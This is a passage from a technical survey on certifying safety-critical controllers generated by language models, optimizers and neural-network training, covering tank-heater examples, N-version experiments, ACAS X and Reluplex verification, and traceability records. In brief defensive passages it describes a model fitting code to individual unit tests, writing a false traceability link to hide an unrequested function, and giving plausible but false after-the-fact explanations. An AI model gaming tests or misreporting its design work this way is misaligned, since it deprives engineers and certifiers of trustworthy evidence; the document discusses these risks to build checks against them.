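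One failure was in a shift register, a row of four bits in which each bit moves one place at every step. A correct program must assign the last bit first, or it overwrites values it still needs. A program by GPT-4o started with the first bit, so one new value spread through all four bits at once. Two scans later a reset cleared the register and the outputs matched again, so a test that checked only the final outputs would have passed this program.

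Such misses are common. Comparing only the last scan would have missed 98 of 157 failures from five models, and comparing every fifth scan would have missed 34. If an error delayed the tank heater's "off" command by two 0.5-second scans, the contents would gain another 0.8 °C and peak at 95.2 °C, but a test that checked the heater only at the end would find it off.

When the models wrote programs directly, they matched 87% of the references that had up to 20 lines, but only 49% of those with more than 80. Models newer than GPT-4o probably do better, but the longest reference had only 170 lines. Chen and colleagues also used simulated time, so their results don't cover the speed of real hardware.

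### C and C++ under the MISRA rules

Most safety-critical code for vehicles is in C or C++, and developers usually follow the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association (MISRA) guidelines. The guidelines restrict or ban constructs that are easy to misuse or whose behavior the language leaves undefined.

In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, Umer (2025) asked five free chatbots for C++ code that calculates checksums and complies fully with MISRA. None of the programs complied. They were 52 to 69 lines long and had 13 to 67 violations each. DeepSeek's program had the fewest violations but did not compile. Twelve of the 18 violations in ChatGPT's program came from one line of test data, and ChatGPT corrected another violation when Umer pointed it out.

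Those chatbots are now several generations old, so the counts are weak evidence about current models. Violations are also easy to deal with because a static analysis tool finds most of them and the model can then fix them. Kirchner and Knoll (2025), in *Generating Automotive Code*, built such a loop for an adaptive cruise control system in C++. Their tools compile the code, check it against rules such as MISRA, run unit tests and finally try it in a driving simulator.

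MISRA compliance makes the code easier to analyze and its behavior more predictable, but it doesn't establish whether the tank's threshold should be 90 or 93.

Kirchner and Knoll also withhold the details of failed unit tests from the model, so that it can't fit the code to individual tests. FORGE instead returns as much detail as possible. This is less risky with a proof, because a proof covers every input the condition allows. With unit tests, a model could pass a test at 91 °C by adding a special case for 91.

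### When one model writes both the code and the tests

Suppose the tank has two temperature sensors, and the requirement is to turn the heater off "when the sensors read 90 °C or more". The engineer who wrote it meant either sensor, so that the tank stays safe if one fails. A language model instead writes code that turns the heater off only when both sensors read 90 °C or more. The code leaves the heater on at readings of 94 °C and 70 °C, and all the tests pass because the model's test for those readings checks that the heater is on.

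A test is in effect a small second version of the program, because its author has to work out the right answer for a given input. The evidence on separately written programs is therefore a good guide to how much independent tests can add. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson) reports the classic experiment, in which 27 separately written versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) emphasizes that the individual versions were extremely reliable. Even competent authors can therefore make the same mistakes.

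In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification, which describes a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They used five coding tools, 23 language models and three programming languages to produce 69 candidate programs, of which 48 passed the acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. At least two programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

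Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. The specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many versions instead used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake would report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6, although they do.

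Changing the programming language or the tool often did not change which inputs caused failures. In 81 of 146 pairs of faulty versions in different languages, both versions failed on exactly the same inputs. Other failures occurred because the specification was ambiguous about how to measure an angle. Changing the model or language would not remove this ambiguity.

Redundancy still helped when Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three versions and let each group decide by majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. Voting removed the mistakes that only one version in a group made, but not those that two or three shared. The human experiment doesn't rule out such a benefit either. Knight and Leveson point out in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that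 they had tested only whether versions fail independently.

A larger study by Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found less benefit when it compared programs by twelve models on 224 contest problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, voting gave only 24% of that improvement. Asking the model to reason step by step or to be creative barely changed which tests its programs failed.

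The overlap was greater on edge cases, such as the largest or smallest permitted input. This is a problem for control software because many safety requirements concern behavior at a limit. Several of the twelve models were older or smaller, and stronger models' mistakes tended to overlap less with those of other models. But different programs from the same strong model still tended to fail on the same inputs.

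### How much independence engineers can arrange

An engineer can measure how far two programs are from independent. If they fail $F_1$ and $F_2$ of $T$ tests, and every test is equally likely to expose a failure, independence predicts this many shared failures:

$$E = \frac{F_1 F_2}{T}$$

If two programs each fail 10 of 1,000 tests and their failures are independent, they should share 0.1 failures on average. If they share eight, a vote between programs like these will add little assurance, and so will tests written by the model that wrote one of them. This comparison requires trustworthy expected test results, and it can't detect a misreading of the requirements that the programs share with those results.

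Using a separate session of the same model to write tests provides only weak independence. Chen and colleagues had a model write tests in a separate session before any code existed, then used those tests to choose among several candidate programs. Together with automatic repair of compilation errors, this raised the share of correct programs from 75% to 83%. The separation prevents the model from copying expected results out of the code, but the model can still misread the requirement in the same way in both sessions. Chen and colleagues treat the tests as fallible and use the hidden reference programs to make the final judgment of correctness. A safety project should likewise use a model's own tests to improve the code, but get its acceptance evidence from another source.

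A model from a different developer is a better choice for writing tests, provided it is also strong. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, groups from a single model gained less from voting than mixed groups but were more reliable overall (0.94 against 0.91), probably because more of the single-model groups came from strong models. Adding a weak model for variety could therefore make the result worse.

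Disagreement between models is useful even if nobody knows which one is right. If three models write tests for the two-sensor requirement and only one model's tests require the heater to be off when the sensors read 94 and 70, an engineer can ask whoever wrote the requirement what it means. Agreement is much weaker evidence, since all three models may have used the most obvious reading of an ambiguous sentence.

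Expected results are most independent of the model when they come from people and physical facts it did not influence. A plant engineer can write down what the heater should do for a dozen pairs of readings, including a case where one sensor is stuck low, without seeing the code or the model's tests. A simulation based on the measured heating rate can then show whether the contents stay below 95 °C. If the simulated temperature reaches 97 °C, the requirement was misread or wrong, even if all the generated tests passed.

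## Verifying controllers produced by optimization, evolution or training

Engineers can read a controller that a language model writes in C or Java, but search methods can produce a controller with no readable design, such as a table of numbers, a circuit or the weights of a neural network. The certifier can only check how such a controller behaves and whether the search took place under conditions like those the controller will face.

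### A circuit that used more than its wiring

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, let a search program design a circuit on a real field-programmable gate array, a chip with a grid of small logic cells that software can configure and connect. The circuit used 100 of these cells and had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It had no outside components and no clock, which an engineer would normally use to time the tone. Its cells react about a hundred thousand times faster than the tones repeat.

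The search used a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates through selection and random change. It began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each of which configured all 100 cells. In every generation:

1. The program loaded each string onto the chip and played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order.
2. An analog circuit added up the output voltage during each burst.
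3. The program scored the string by how much the totals for the two tones differed.
4. It copied the best string unchanged and bred the other 49 from high-scoring parents, flipping 2.7 bits in each on average.

If $i_t$ is the voltage total for burst $t$, the score is:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{10}\left|\,k_1 \sum_{t \in 1\text{ kHz}} i_t \;-\; k_2 \sum_{t \in 10\text{ kHz}} i_t\,\right|$$

Thompson set the constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ so that a circuit that copied its input to its output would score zero. Without this, tiny measurement differences gave such circuits a small score, and the search could not progress beyond them. Because the score is the only specification in this kind of search, any error in it is a specification error.

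After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit worked perfectly as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope. To find out which cells it needed, he first traced every connection that could lead to the output, which left about half of the circuit. Next he fixed the outputs of individual cells at constant values and kept each one fixed if performance did not suffer. Only 32 cells had to remain active, and some of them had no path to the output. Fixing the output of one such cell severely disrupted the circuit, although no other cell used that output. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbors through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

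A proof based on the wiring diagram would therefore have described a different circuit from the one on the chip. Axon's processor model had a similar gap because it omitted the reserved register. An engineer could add that missing rule, but nobody knows exactly which physical effects Thompson's circuit depends on.

The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it evolved. The chip stayed within about 5 °C of 31.2 °C during evolution, and the circuit worked throughout that range. At 43.0 °C and at 23.5 °C, its output briefly jumped to the wrong voltage for one of the tones. Its timing depended only on the speed of its components, which changes with temperature. When Thompson moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new location, and 100 more generations restored perfect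 performance.

The circuit degraded when conditions changed but kept working. For a safety function, even brief wrong outputs could be unacceptable. No document listed the temperature range or the region of the chip as an assumption. Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. He was not certain this would work, because no search can include every combination of conditions.

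### Computing collision advice from costs

The design of ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems for aircraft, is much better documented. Its predecessor, TCAS, uses a large set of rules written by engineers to tell pilots of large aircraft to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how an optimizer replaces those rules with a table of numbers. For each combination of relative altitude, speed and distance it covers, the table gives a score to each possible advisory. The system looks up the current situation once per second and issues the advisory with the best score.

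Engineers supply the optimizer with a model and a set of penalties. The model gives the probability of each possible next situation after each advisory, accounting for the chance that the pilot responds late. A near midair collision (coming within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of another aircraft) carries a very high penalty. Issuing an advisory carries a low penalty, and reversing or strengthening it adds more.

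The optimizer uses dynamic programming, which starts at the moment of a possible collision and works backward one step at a time. Let $V_t(s)$ be the lowest expected cost from situation $s$ at time $t$, $c(s,a)$ the immediate cost of advisory $a$, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ the probability that $s'$ comes next:

$$V_t(s) = \min_a \Big[\, c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s') \Big]$$

The costs at the final step are known, so the optimizer can work backward, using the costs at each step to calculate those at the step before it. This takes about ten minutes on a desktop computer, even though there are more possible flight paths than particles in the universe.

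Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collision costs 10,000 and an advisory costs 10:

| Collision risk if silent | Collision risk after "climb" | Expected cost of silence | Expected cost of "climb" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 100 | 10 + 5 = 15 | Climb |
| 0.08% | 0.01% | 8 | 10 + 1 = 11 | Silence |

In the second situation, the system deliberately stays silent although an advisory would reduce the risk, because pilots lose trust in a system that interrupts them too often. If engineers double the penalty for a collision, silence has a penalty of 16 and "climb" has a penalty of 12, so the system advises a climb instead. Engineers can change the system's behavior in thousands of situations this way without writing a rule for any of them.

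Experts reviewed each version of the table and asked for changes such as fewer reversals. The engineers then adjusted the optimization and tested the new version in simulations, including more than 100,000 encounters recorded by radar. After six rounds, ACAS X issued 40% fewer alerts than TCAS. The risk of a near midair collision was 4.8% of what it would be with no avoidance system, compared with 9.0% for TCAS.

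Tuning the optimizer's objective can't compensate for something missing from the model. ACAS X issued 38% more advisories than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways, because Kochenderfer and colleagues had not modeled those approaches. Assumptions about pilots matter too. In a simplified version that assumed pilots always take exactly five seconds to respond, the optimized system never issued an alert with less than five seconds left, because under that assumption the alert could not help. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that the system can become less safe when pilots deviate from such a fixed response. The full ACAS X model therefore includes a wide range of response delays.

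An assessor can inspect the model and the costs and recompute the table, none of which is possible for Thompson's circuit. But this only confirms that the table is the best one for that model, so an independent check has to start from something other than the model.

### Comparing the table with proved safe regions

The table defines more than 29 million regions between its stored points, too many for a direct proof. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) instead used the physics of flight to work out when each advisory is safe, then compared the table's advisories with those conditions.

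Take the advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more. The least a pilot can do to comply is to accelerate upward at a minimum rate $a$ until the aircraft reaches the required vertical speed $v^*$, then hold it. If the aircraft starts at vertical speed $v$, with all speeds measured relative to the intruder, its height after $t$ seconds is:

$$h(t) = \begin{cases} vt + \tfrac{a}{2}t^2 & \text{if } t < \dfrac{v^*-v}{a} \\[2mm] v^*t - \dfrac{(v^*-v)^2}{2a} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

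Every pilot who complies flies on or above this path. An intruder at horizontal distance $r$ and relative height $H$, closing at speed $r_v$, is therefore safe if at every moment it is more than 500 ft to one side or more than 100 ft below the path:

$$\forall t \ge 0,\quad |r - r_v t| > 500 \;\;\text{or}\;\; H - h(t) < -100$$

Jeannin and colleagues used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion, to prove that advisories meeting this condition prevent every near midair collision. The theorem assumes that the intruder keeps a constant vertical speed, that both aircraft fly straight as seen from above, and that the pilot complies. The researchers later extended the theorem to pilots who respond after a delay. The proofs took on the order of hundreds of hours of skilled work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance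 with Active Corners* (2022), which presents a way to derive such regions automatically.

A condition on "every moment" suits a proof but is awkward to test, so Jeannin and colleagues also derived formulas that a program can evaluate directly and proved them equivalent to the condition. They then checked the 648 billion situations for which the table stores scores, which took about eight days on a cluster of 480 processor cores. They counted a situation as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the condition and another available advisory would have passed.

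They found about 15 billion counterexamples. Many were harmless, because the condition requires the first advisory to be enough on its own, while ACAS X often starts with a mild one and strengthens it later. A second condition accepts any advisory that a later one can still correct. It left between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, depending on how quickly and sharply the pilot was assumed to react.

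One counterexample to the first condition shows the advice causing the danger. An aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at 1,980 ft/min. An intruder 4,000 ft away and 600 ft higher is descending at 1,500 ft/min, and the two are closing at 200 ft/s, so they will meet in 20 seconds. If neither pilot does anything, the height difference shrinks by 58 ft every second:

$$600 - 58 \times 20 = -560\ \text{ft}$$

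The climbing aircraft would pass 560 ft above the intruder. But the table's advice is "do not climb". A pilot who obeys immediately, slowing the climb at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, gains only another 68 ft before leveling off. Meanwhile the intruder descends 500 ft:

$$600 - 500 - 68 = 32\ \text{ft}$$

The result is a near midair collision unless a later advisory corrects the first. The ACAS X developers had independently found this behavior through simulation and were already fixing it.

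In a counterexample to the second condition, no later advisory can prevent the collision. Both aircraft are descending, and the intruder is 300 ft higher and descending faster. The table's advisory is to keep descending, but the strongest descent advisory is for 2,500 ft/min, and the intruder is descending at 3,000 ft/min. A climb advisory would have avoided the collision.

Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test, not a verification. They checked the stored points but not the values that ACAS X interpolates between them, and they assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions. A failed condition also does not always mean danger, because some conditions are stricter than necessary. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) later relaxed a different simplification by letting the two pilots make decisions independently.

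The safe regions don't depend on how the table was produced, so engineers can use the same theorem to check a retuned table, as long as the theorem's assumptions still hold.

### Proving properties of neural networks

ACAS Xu is the version for large unmanned aircraft. Developers built an early prototype from 45 neural networks, each with 300 nodes that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU). A ReLU node computes a weighted sum and replaces a negative result with zero:

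$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$$

Each node is either active or inactive, and its arithmetic is linear in each case. A verifier could in principle check every combination, but 300 nodes have $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids most of this work by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear constraints. The verifier looks for an input that violates the property. It allows a node's input and output to disagree temporarily, repairs these disagreements one at a time, and splits a node into its two cases only when it has to. If it covers all the cases without finding a violation, the property holds for every input in the stated range.

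A small network for the tank shows how this can work. The network has three nodes and turns the heater on when its output $y$ is positive, where $x$ is the temperature reading:

$$y = 9 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-80) + 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-88) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-100)$$

The requirement is that the heater is off at every reading from 90 to 120 °C. The verifier searches that range for a reading with $y > 0$. The first two nodes are active throughout it, so only the third needs splitting:

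| Third node | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive, 90 to 100 °C | $45 - 0.5x$ | Never positive, so no violation |
| Active, above 100 °C | $1.5x - 155$ | Positive above 103.3 °C, for example 2.5 at 105 °C |

The network turns the heater back on when the tank is dangerously hot. Few programmers would make this mistake when writing a single comparison, but training could easily produce it if the data contained no readings above 100 °C.

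Katz and colleagues proved several properties of the ACAS Xu networks. For example, a network always reports "clear of conflict", meaning that the aircraft can keep its course, if the intruder is far enough away, and never reports it if the intruder is close and on a collision course. Together, these properties rule out networks that always order a turn or never order one. Katz and colleagues also proved robustness at certain inputs, meaning that small changes to those inputs do not change the advice.

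These networks were about ten times larger than any that earlier methods could verify, but the problem is NP-complete, so verification time can grow exponentially in the worst case. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies case splitting as the main obstacle. Newer verifiers usually start by calculating upper and lower bounds for every node, which can settle many nodes without splitting. Other work extends the approach to different kinds of network. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for example, presents a framework for convolutional networks, which often process camera images.

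Such a proof also doesn't guarantee a safe flight. Reluplex's proofs assume exact real arithmetic, but the aircraft's computer rounds every result, so engineers need to show that rounding can't change the advice. Even a correct network can also receive a wrong position from a sensor.

### Why code coverage and traceability say little about weights

A neural network runs on a short program that multiplies, adds and applies the ReLU function in a loop, and a single input can execute almost every line. The standards' coverage measures would therefore be easy to satisfy and would reveal very little.

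Counting nodes instead of lines doesn't solve the problem. When the tank's network is tested at 70 °C, all three nodes are inactive and the network correctly turns the heater on. At 102 °C, all three are active and it correctly turns the heater off. These two tests exercise every node both active and inactive, but they miss the fault at 105 °C.

Traceability fails because training adjusts many weights at once to fit all the examples, so no one can search the weights for an unrequested function. EASA acknowledges that a trained model's behavior may be difficult to describe fully by passing requirements down from the system to its parts, and says that this behavior cannot be separated from the data and the learning process.

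Regulators therefore want evidence about that data and process, an approach known as learning assurance. For a network that controls the tank, it could look like this:

| Subject of the evidence | Question for the developers | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | Which temperatures, fill levels and heating rates may the network face? | The owner fits a heater that is more powerful than any in the domain |
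| Data | Do the examples cover the whole domain, and are their labels correct? | No example has a reading above 100 °C |
| Training and selection | Did the developers record the settings and keep the final test data separate? | They chose the network that did best on the final test, so its score is too optimistic |
| Verification | Does the network perform well on new inputs and under small disturbances? | One degree of sensor error turns the heater back on |

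Thompson planned to evolve a circuit on ten chips at different temperatures, which in effect set a data requirement for a defined operating domain. Kochenderfer and colleagues left a gap in the data by omitting parallel runways.

As with the process evidence for ordinary software, nobody has measured how much good data management reduces the rate of dangerous failures, and testing can't provide the missing evidence. Even 3 million correct answers on independent, realistic inputs would only support the claim that a network fails at most once per million inputs. A network that gives advice once per second could meet that limit and still fail about once every 12 days.

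### The status of the aviation rules in 2026

EASA's rules for AI in aviation were still unfinished in autumn 2026. The agency published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, partly in response to the European Union's AI Act. It contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the public comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its replies by September. A second proposal is meant to apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

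Unmanned Airspace reports that the first proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them (Level 2). A network that advises a pilot would probably fall under Level 1, but the same network would probably fall under Level 3 if it steered an unmanned aircraft with little or no human intervention. EASA has addressed Level 3 only in the proposed new issue of its concept paper.

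The industry standard is also late. A joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE began work in 2019 and first published SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which analyzes why existing standards can't be relied on for AI. The committee's main document, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, covers the development and assurance of aeronautical systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September that year. SAE and EUROCAE's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), targeted publication in June 2026, but the ELISA workshop slides from 2026 give the end of 2026.

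Guidance on reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error, will take longer. EUROCAE lists a separate analysis of what the standard lacks for this method, with a target date of June 2027. The gap is important for control software because reinforcement learning is a common way to train a controller when nobody can supply the correct command for each situation.

An applicant with a learned controller can use the drafts as a guide, but still has to agree with the authority on what evidence it will accept.

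### Whether a proof can cover what nobody wrote down

A proof about a network covers only the properties that someone could write down. The two ACAS Xu properties about "clear of conflict" cover the easy cases, where the intruder is either far away or dangerously close. In between, the network has to select when to turn and in which direction, and neither property specifies the correct choice.

Proofs about ordinary code have the same limit, but a reviewer reading the code may notice something missing from the specification. Nothing about the third node in the tank's network looks wrong, so an engineer has to ask about readings above 100 °C to find the fault.

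But engineers don't always have to think of each dangerous case. Jeannin and colleagues defined one hazard, a near midair collision, and derived from it a condition that applies to every situation and every advisory, so they did not need to suspect the "do not climb" advice in advance. Similarly, the tank's 95 °C limit and the facts about the heater determine when the heater must be off. The objection is therefore weaker when engineers can define the hazard physically and model the equipment.

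Applying this method to ACAS Xu would take more work. The safe regions are for climbing and descending, while the ACAS Xu networks issue turn advisories. The formulas for the regions also contain squared terms, and Reluplex accepts only linear properties. Engineers would have to approximate each region with flat-sided shapes that include no unsafe points.

The objection is much stronger for a network that interprets camera images. Nobody can write a formula for all the images that show a person on a runway. Engineers can prove that the network's output stays the same for all images close to a particular one, but if the network fails to detect the person in that image, the proof only shows that it also fails on the similar ones. Evidence that the network detects people at all has to come from tests and data. For such a network, a certifier should ask for a separate safeguard, such as a run-time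 monitor, whose limits engineers can state and check.

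## Restoring the design record and building the safety case

A proof about a controller covers only the properties someone wrote down, so an assessor also needs a way to find behavior that nobody requested. Engineers normally find such behavior through the design record, which consists of the requirements, design decisions, code, tests and the links between them. If a generator leaves gaps in this record, the developers have to fill them before they can argue that the system is safe.

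### What the record is for

If a function serves no requirement, either a requirement is missing or the function shouldn't be there. Without links between requirements and functions, an engineer may not notice such a function.

The record also shows what a change affects. If the tank's owner wants a more powerful heater, an engineer can follow the links from the heating rate to the 90 °C threshold and the 1.25-second cycle limit, and then to the tests that need repeating.

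After an accident, investigators would work in the other direction, from the heater command to the line of code that issued it, and then to the requirement and reasoning behind that line. They need to know whether the designers overlooked the situation or considered it and accepted the risk, which they can't determine from the code alone. NASA's software engineering handbook therefore instructs project managers to maintain links between the software requirements and the system's hazards.

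### Links in both directions under DO-178C

Under DO-178C, traceability links run from system requirements to software requirements, and from there to source code and tests. AFuzion's *DO-178 & DO-254 Traceability* warns that simple forward tracing gives developers no way to isolate unused code. NASA's handbook shows a table that supports tracing in both directions. Engineers fill in one column per level from left to right, and a reviewer can read each row from right to left.

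Engineers call a requirement "derived" when it comes from a design decision and has no parent at the level above. The tank's 1.25-second limit is derived because the system requirement specifies only 95 °C, and the designers needed a time limit once they chose to read the sensor in a loop. Developers have to pass derived requirements to the people who analyze the safety of the whole system, who would otherwise never see them.

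A reviewer who finds code with no requirement has to work out how it got there:

- If the code is necessary, the developers write the missing requirement and have the safety engineers analyze it.
- If the code is left over from a mistake, the developers remove it.
- If the code belongs to another configuration, such as a routine for a second heater that this tank doesn't have, it may stay. The design must then explain what keeps this deactivated code from running.

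Johnson's *Software Development* reproduces part of DO-178B's list of what a design description must contain. The list includes derived requirements, the means of keeping deactivated code disabled, and the rationale for design decisions that trace to safety-related requirements. Of these, a generator is least likely to supply the rationale.

### A record for generated code

Developers can't read a language model's reasons from its weights, but they can record what went into the model and what came out. For the tank, they could follow this procedure:

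1. Number every requirement before generation starts, and record its parent or mark it as derived.
2. For each session, keep the full prompt, the files the model could read, the exact model version and the settings.
3. Keep every output, including rejected drafts, compiler messages and failed proofs, and mark the lines that people edited afterward.
4. Link each requirement to the functions that implement it and to the proofs and tests that check it.
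5. List every function without a requirement, and have a person decide whether to remove it or write a requirement for it.
6. Record who approved each item and which version they saw.

A signed build record can connect the approved source code to the installed program. Rejected drafts are also worth keeping because they are the closest substitute for the options a human designer would have considered and discarded. If one draft failed because it ignored stalled readings, a later engineer can avoid repeating the mistake.

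Suppose the tank's controller has three software requirements, and a language model has written four functions:

| Requirement | Parent | Code | Proof | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: At a reading of 90 °C or more, the heater is off | The contents never exceed 95 °C | `limit_heater()` | Covers every reading from 90 °C up | 90 and 91 °C |
| R2: If 1.25 seconds pass without a new reading, the heater is off | Derived from the decision to read the sensor in a loop | `check_cycle()` | Covers every delay of 1.25 seconds or more | A reading 1.3 seconds late |
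| R3: If readings arrive on time and the latest is below 90 °C, the heater is on | The tank reaches its working temperature | `allow_heater()` | Covers every timely reading below 90 °C | 20 and 89 °C |
| None | None | `smooth_reading()` | None | None |

Nobody asked for `smooth_reading()`, which replaces each reading with the average of the last ten. It looks sensible because many control programs smooth noisy sensor readings. It runs in every test, so code coverage doesn't reveal it. The tests also pass if the tester holds each reading steady for a few seconds, because averaging ten equal readings changes nothing. Even the proof of R1 succeeds if it starts from the smoothed value.

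While the tank is heating, though, the average lags behind the sensor. With a reading every 0.5 seconds, the ten readings are on average 2.25 seconds old. The contents can gain 1.8 °C in that time, which raises the earlier worst case of 94.4 °C above the limit:

$$T_{\max} = 94.4 + (0.8 \times 2.25) = 96.2\ °\mathrm{C}$$

The backward trace exposes the function because its row has no requirement. The engineers can delete the function or, if the sensor is noisy, write a derived requirement that limits the smoothing. Averaging $n$ readings adds $0.2(n-1)$ °C to the peak, so three readings would give 94.8 °C and four would use up the margin.

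A language model that also writes the links could defeat this check by attaching `smooth_reading()` to R1, which does mention readings. To test a suspicious link, an engineer can replace the function with one that returns the reading unchanged, then rerun the proof and tests for R1. If they still succeed, R1 doesn't need the function. This procedure would also flag `check_cycle()` if no test included a late reading, but that would help the engineer find the missing test.

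### Documentation from before, during and after generation

Requirements, hazard analyses and the tank's heating calculation are most valuable when people write them before generation, because then nobody can have adapted them to fit the output. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes RADIANT, a method in which people write only the requirements and several cooperating language-model agents generate the rest of the system models. The researchers found that generation was markedly more accurate when engineers split complex requirements into single statements and marked general concepts differently from particular instances.

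A generator that emits documentation as it works can record design details that would be hard to infer from the finished code. Denney and Fischer, in *Certifiable Program Generation*, developed this approach at NASA's Ames Research Center in 2005 for generators that build programs from templates. One of them, AutoFilter, turns differential equations into code that estimates a vehicle's position, speed and orientation. The author of a template knows what the resulting code is for and can add annotations, logical statements about what must hold at certain points in the program. The generator then fills in the code and annotations together.

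In one example, a loop fills an array `a` with numbers that a later loop uses to index an array `b` of $m$ elements. The template's author knows this, so the annotation for the first loop states that every number in `a` lies between 1 and $m$. A simple verification tool works backward through the program and lists the conditions under which every array access stays in bounds. A theorem prover then tries to prove those conditions.

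As with the certificates in credible compilation, the certifier doesn't have to trust the annotations. The proof fails if an annotation is too strong for the prover to establish or too weak to imply the safety condition. Matching errors in the code and the annotation could leave the program computing a wrong result, but a successful proof would still rule out the unsafe array access.

Denney and Fischer, in *Formal Safety Certification of Auto-Generated Aerospace Software*, tried the method on code for the attitude control of the Deep Space 1 probe and for a simulated docking of the Space Shuttle. The annotations were at most about a tenth of the code, and the tool produced up to 865 conditions for one safety rule. For most rules, the prover handled all the conditions, averaging about one second each for the harder ones. The exception was the rule that a program must use every sensor reading,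 which left one unprovable condition in each program. That rule was stricter than necessary, so a person had to review those conditions.

AutoFilter also generated a design document with links to the specification and the code, and the certification tools explained in ordinary language why particular lines were safe. An engineer could click on a line to see the safety conditions it affected, or on a condition to see the lines it came from. The document and explanations covered general rules, such as staying within the bounds of an array, and would not explain why the tank's threshold is 90 °C.

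These annotations are reliable because the prover checks them against the code. A language model's comments on its code are also documentation written during generation, but nothing ensures that they match what the code does. The comment above `smooth_reading()` could say that R1 requires the function even if R1 does not.

RADIANT's links raise the same problem. One agent writes the links from the requirements to the parts of each model, precisely enough for a program to find every part that a changed requirement affects. But a link can point to the wrong part, and the program would still follow it. Wei and colleagues found that dividing the work among agents reliably improved the syntax of the output, though whether it improved the meaning depended on the language model. FORGE's trace files need to be checked for the same errors.

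If the generator left no documentation, a tool can reconstruct some of it from the finished code. Denney and Fischer's *Generating Code Review Documentation for Auto-Generated Mission-Critical Software* describes AutoCert, which needs no access to the generator. Engineers state their assumptions about the inputs and their requirements for the outputs. AutoCert looks for patterns that code generators typically use, such as a set of loops that multiplies two matrices, and a theorem prover checks that the code performs the operation. The resulting report explains step by step how the requirements follow from the assumptions.

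Denney and Fischer used AutoCert on navigation software for NASA's Constellation program. *A Verification-Driven Approach to Traceability and Documentation for Auto-Generated Mathematical Software* explains that without the tool, reviewers of such code have to match details of textbook formulas to it by hand and check units and coordinate frames that are not explicit in the model or the code. AutoCert depends on the regular patterns of rule-based generators, so it would probably work poorly on a language model's code unless coding rules like FORGE's kept the structure regular.

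### Why a reconstructed reason can be plausible and false

AutoCert can show that code meets a requirement, but the same code could have been written for many different reasons. For example, the search program picked the tank's 90 °C threshold because of its simulation score. An engineer later asks a language model to document the number, and the model answers that 90 °C allows for stored heat, sensor error and the time between readings. The arithmetic is correct, but it played no part in the choice. If the search had chosen 93 °C, the model might have written that this leaves a two-degree margin for overshoot, which sounds just as professional even though the overshoot can be 4.4 °C.

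The safety argument needs only a correct explanation, which engineers can check by calculation or measurement. Anyone who wants to change the design also needs to know why the designers or the search program chose the number. Suppose the simulation included a hot spot next to the heating element, but the reconstructed explanation left it out. An engineer who fits a perfect sensor might then raise the threshold to 91 °C, believing that the old value allowed one degree for sensor error, and use up the margin for the hot spot.

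Asking the model that wrote the code doesn't solve the problem, because its explanation also comes after the fact. Engineers can test the explanation by changing the supposed cause. Suppose the explanation for `smooth_reading()` is that the prompt mentioned a noisy sensor. Engineers can delete that phrase and generate the program another 20 times. If smoothing appears as often as before, the phrase was not the reason. If it disappears, the explanation gains some support, though only for that prompt and model version.

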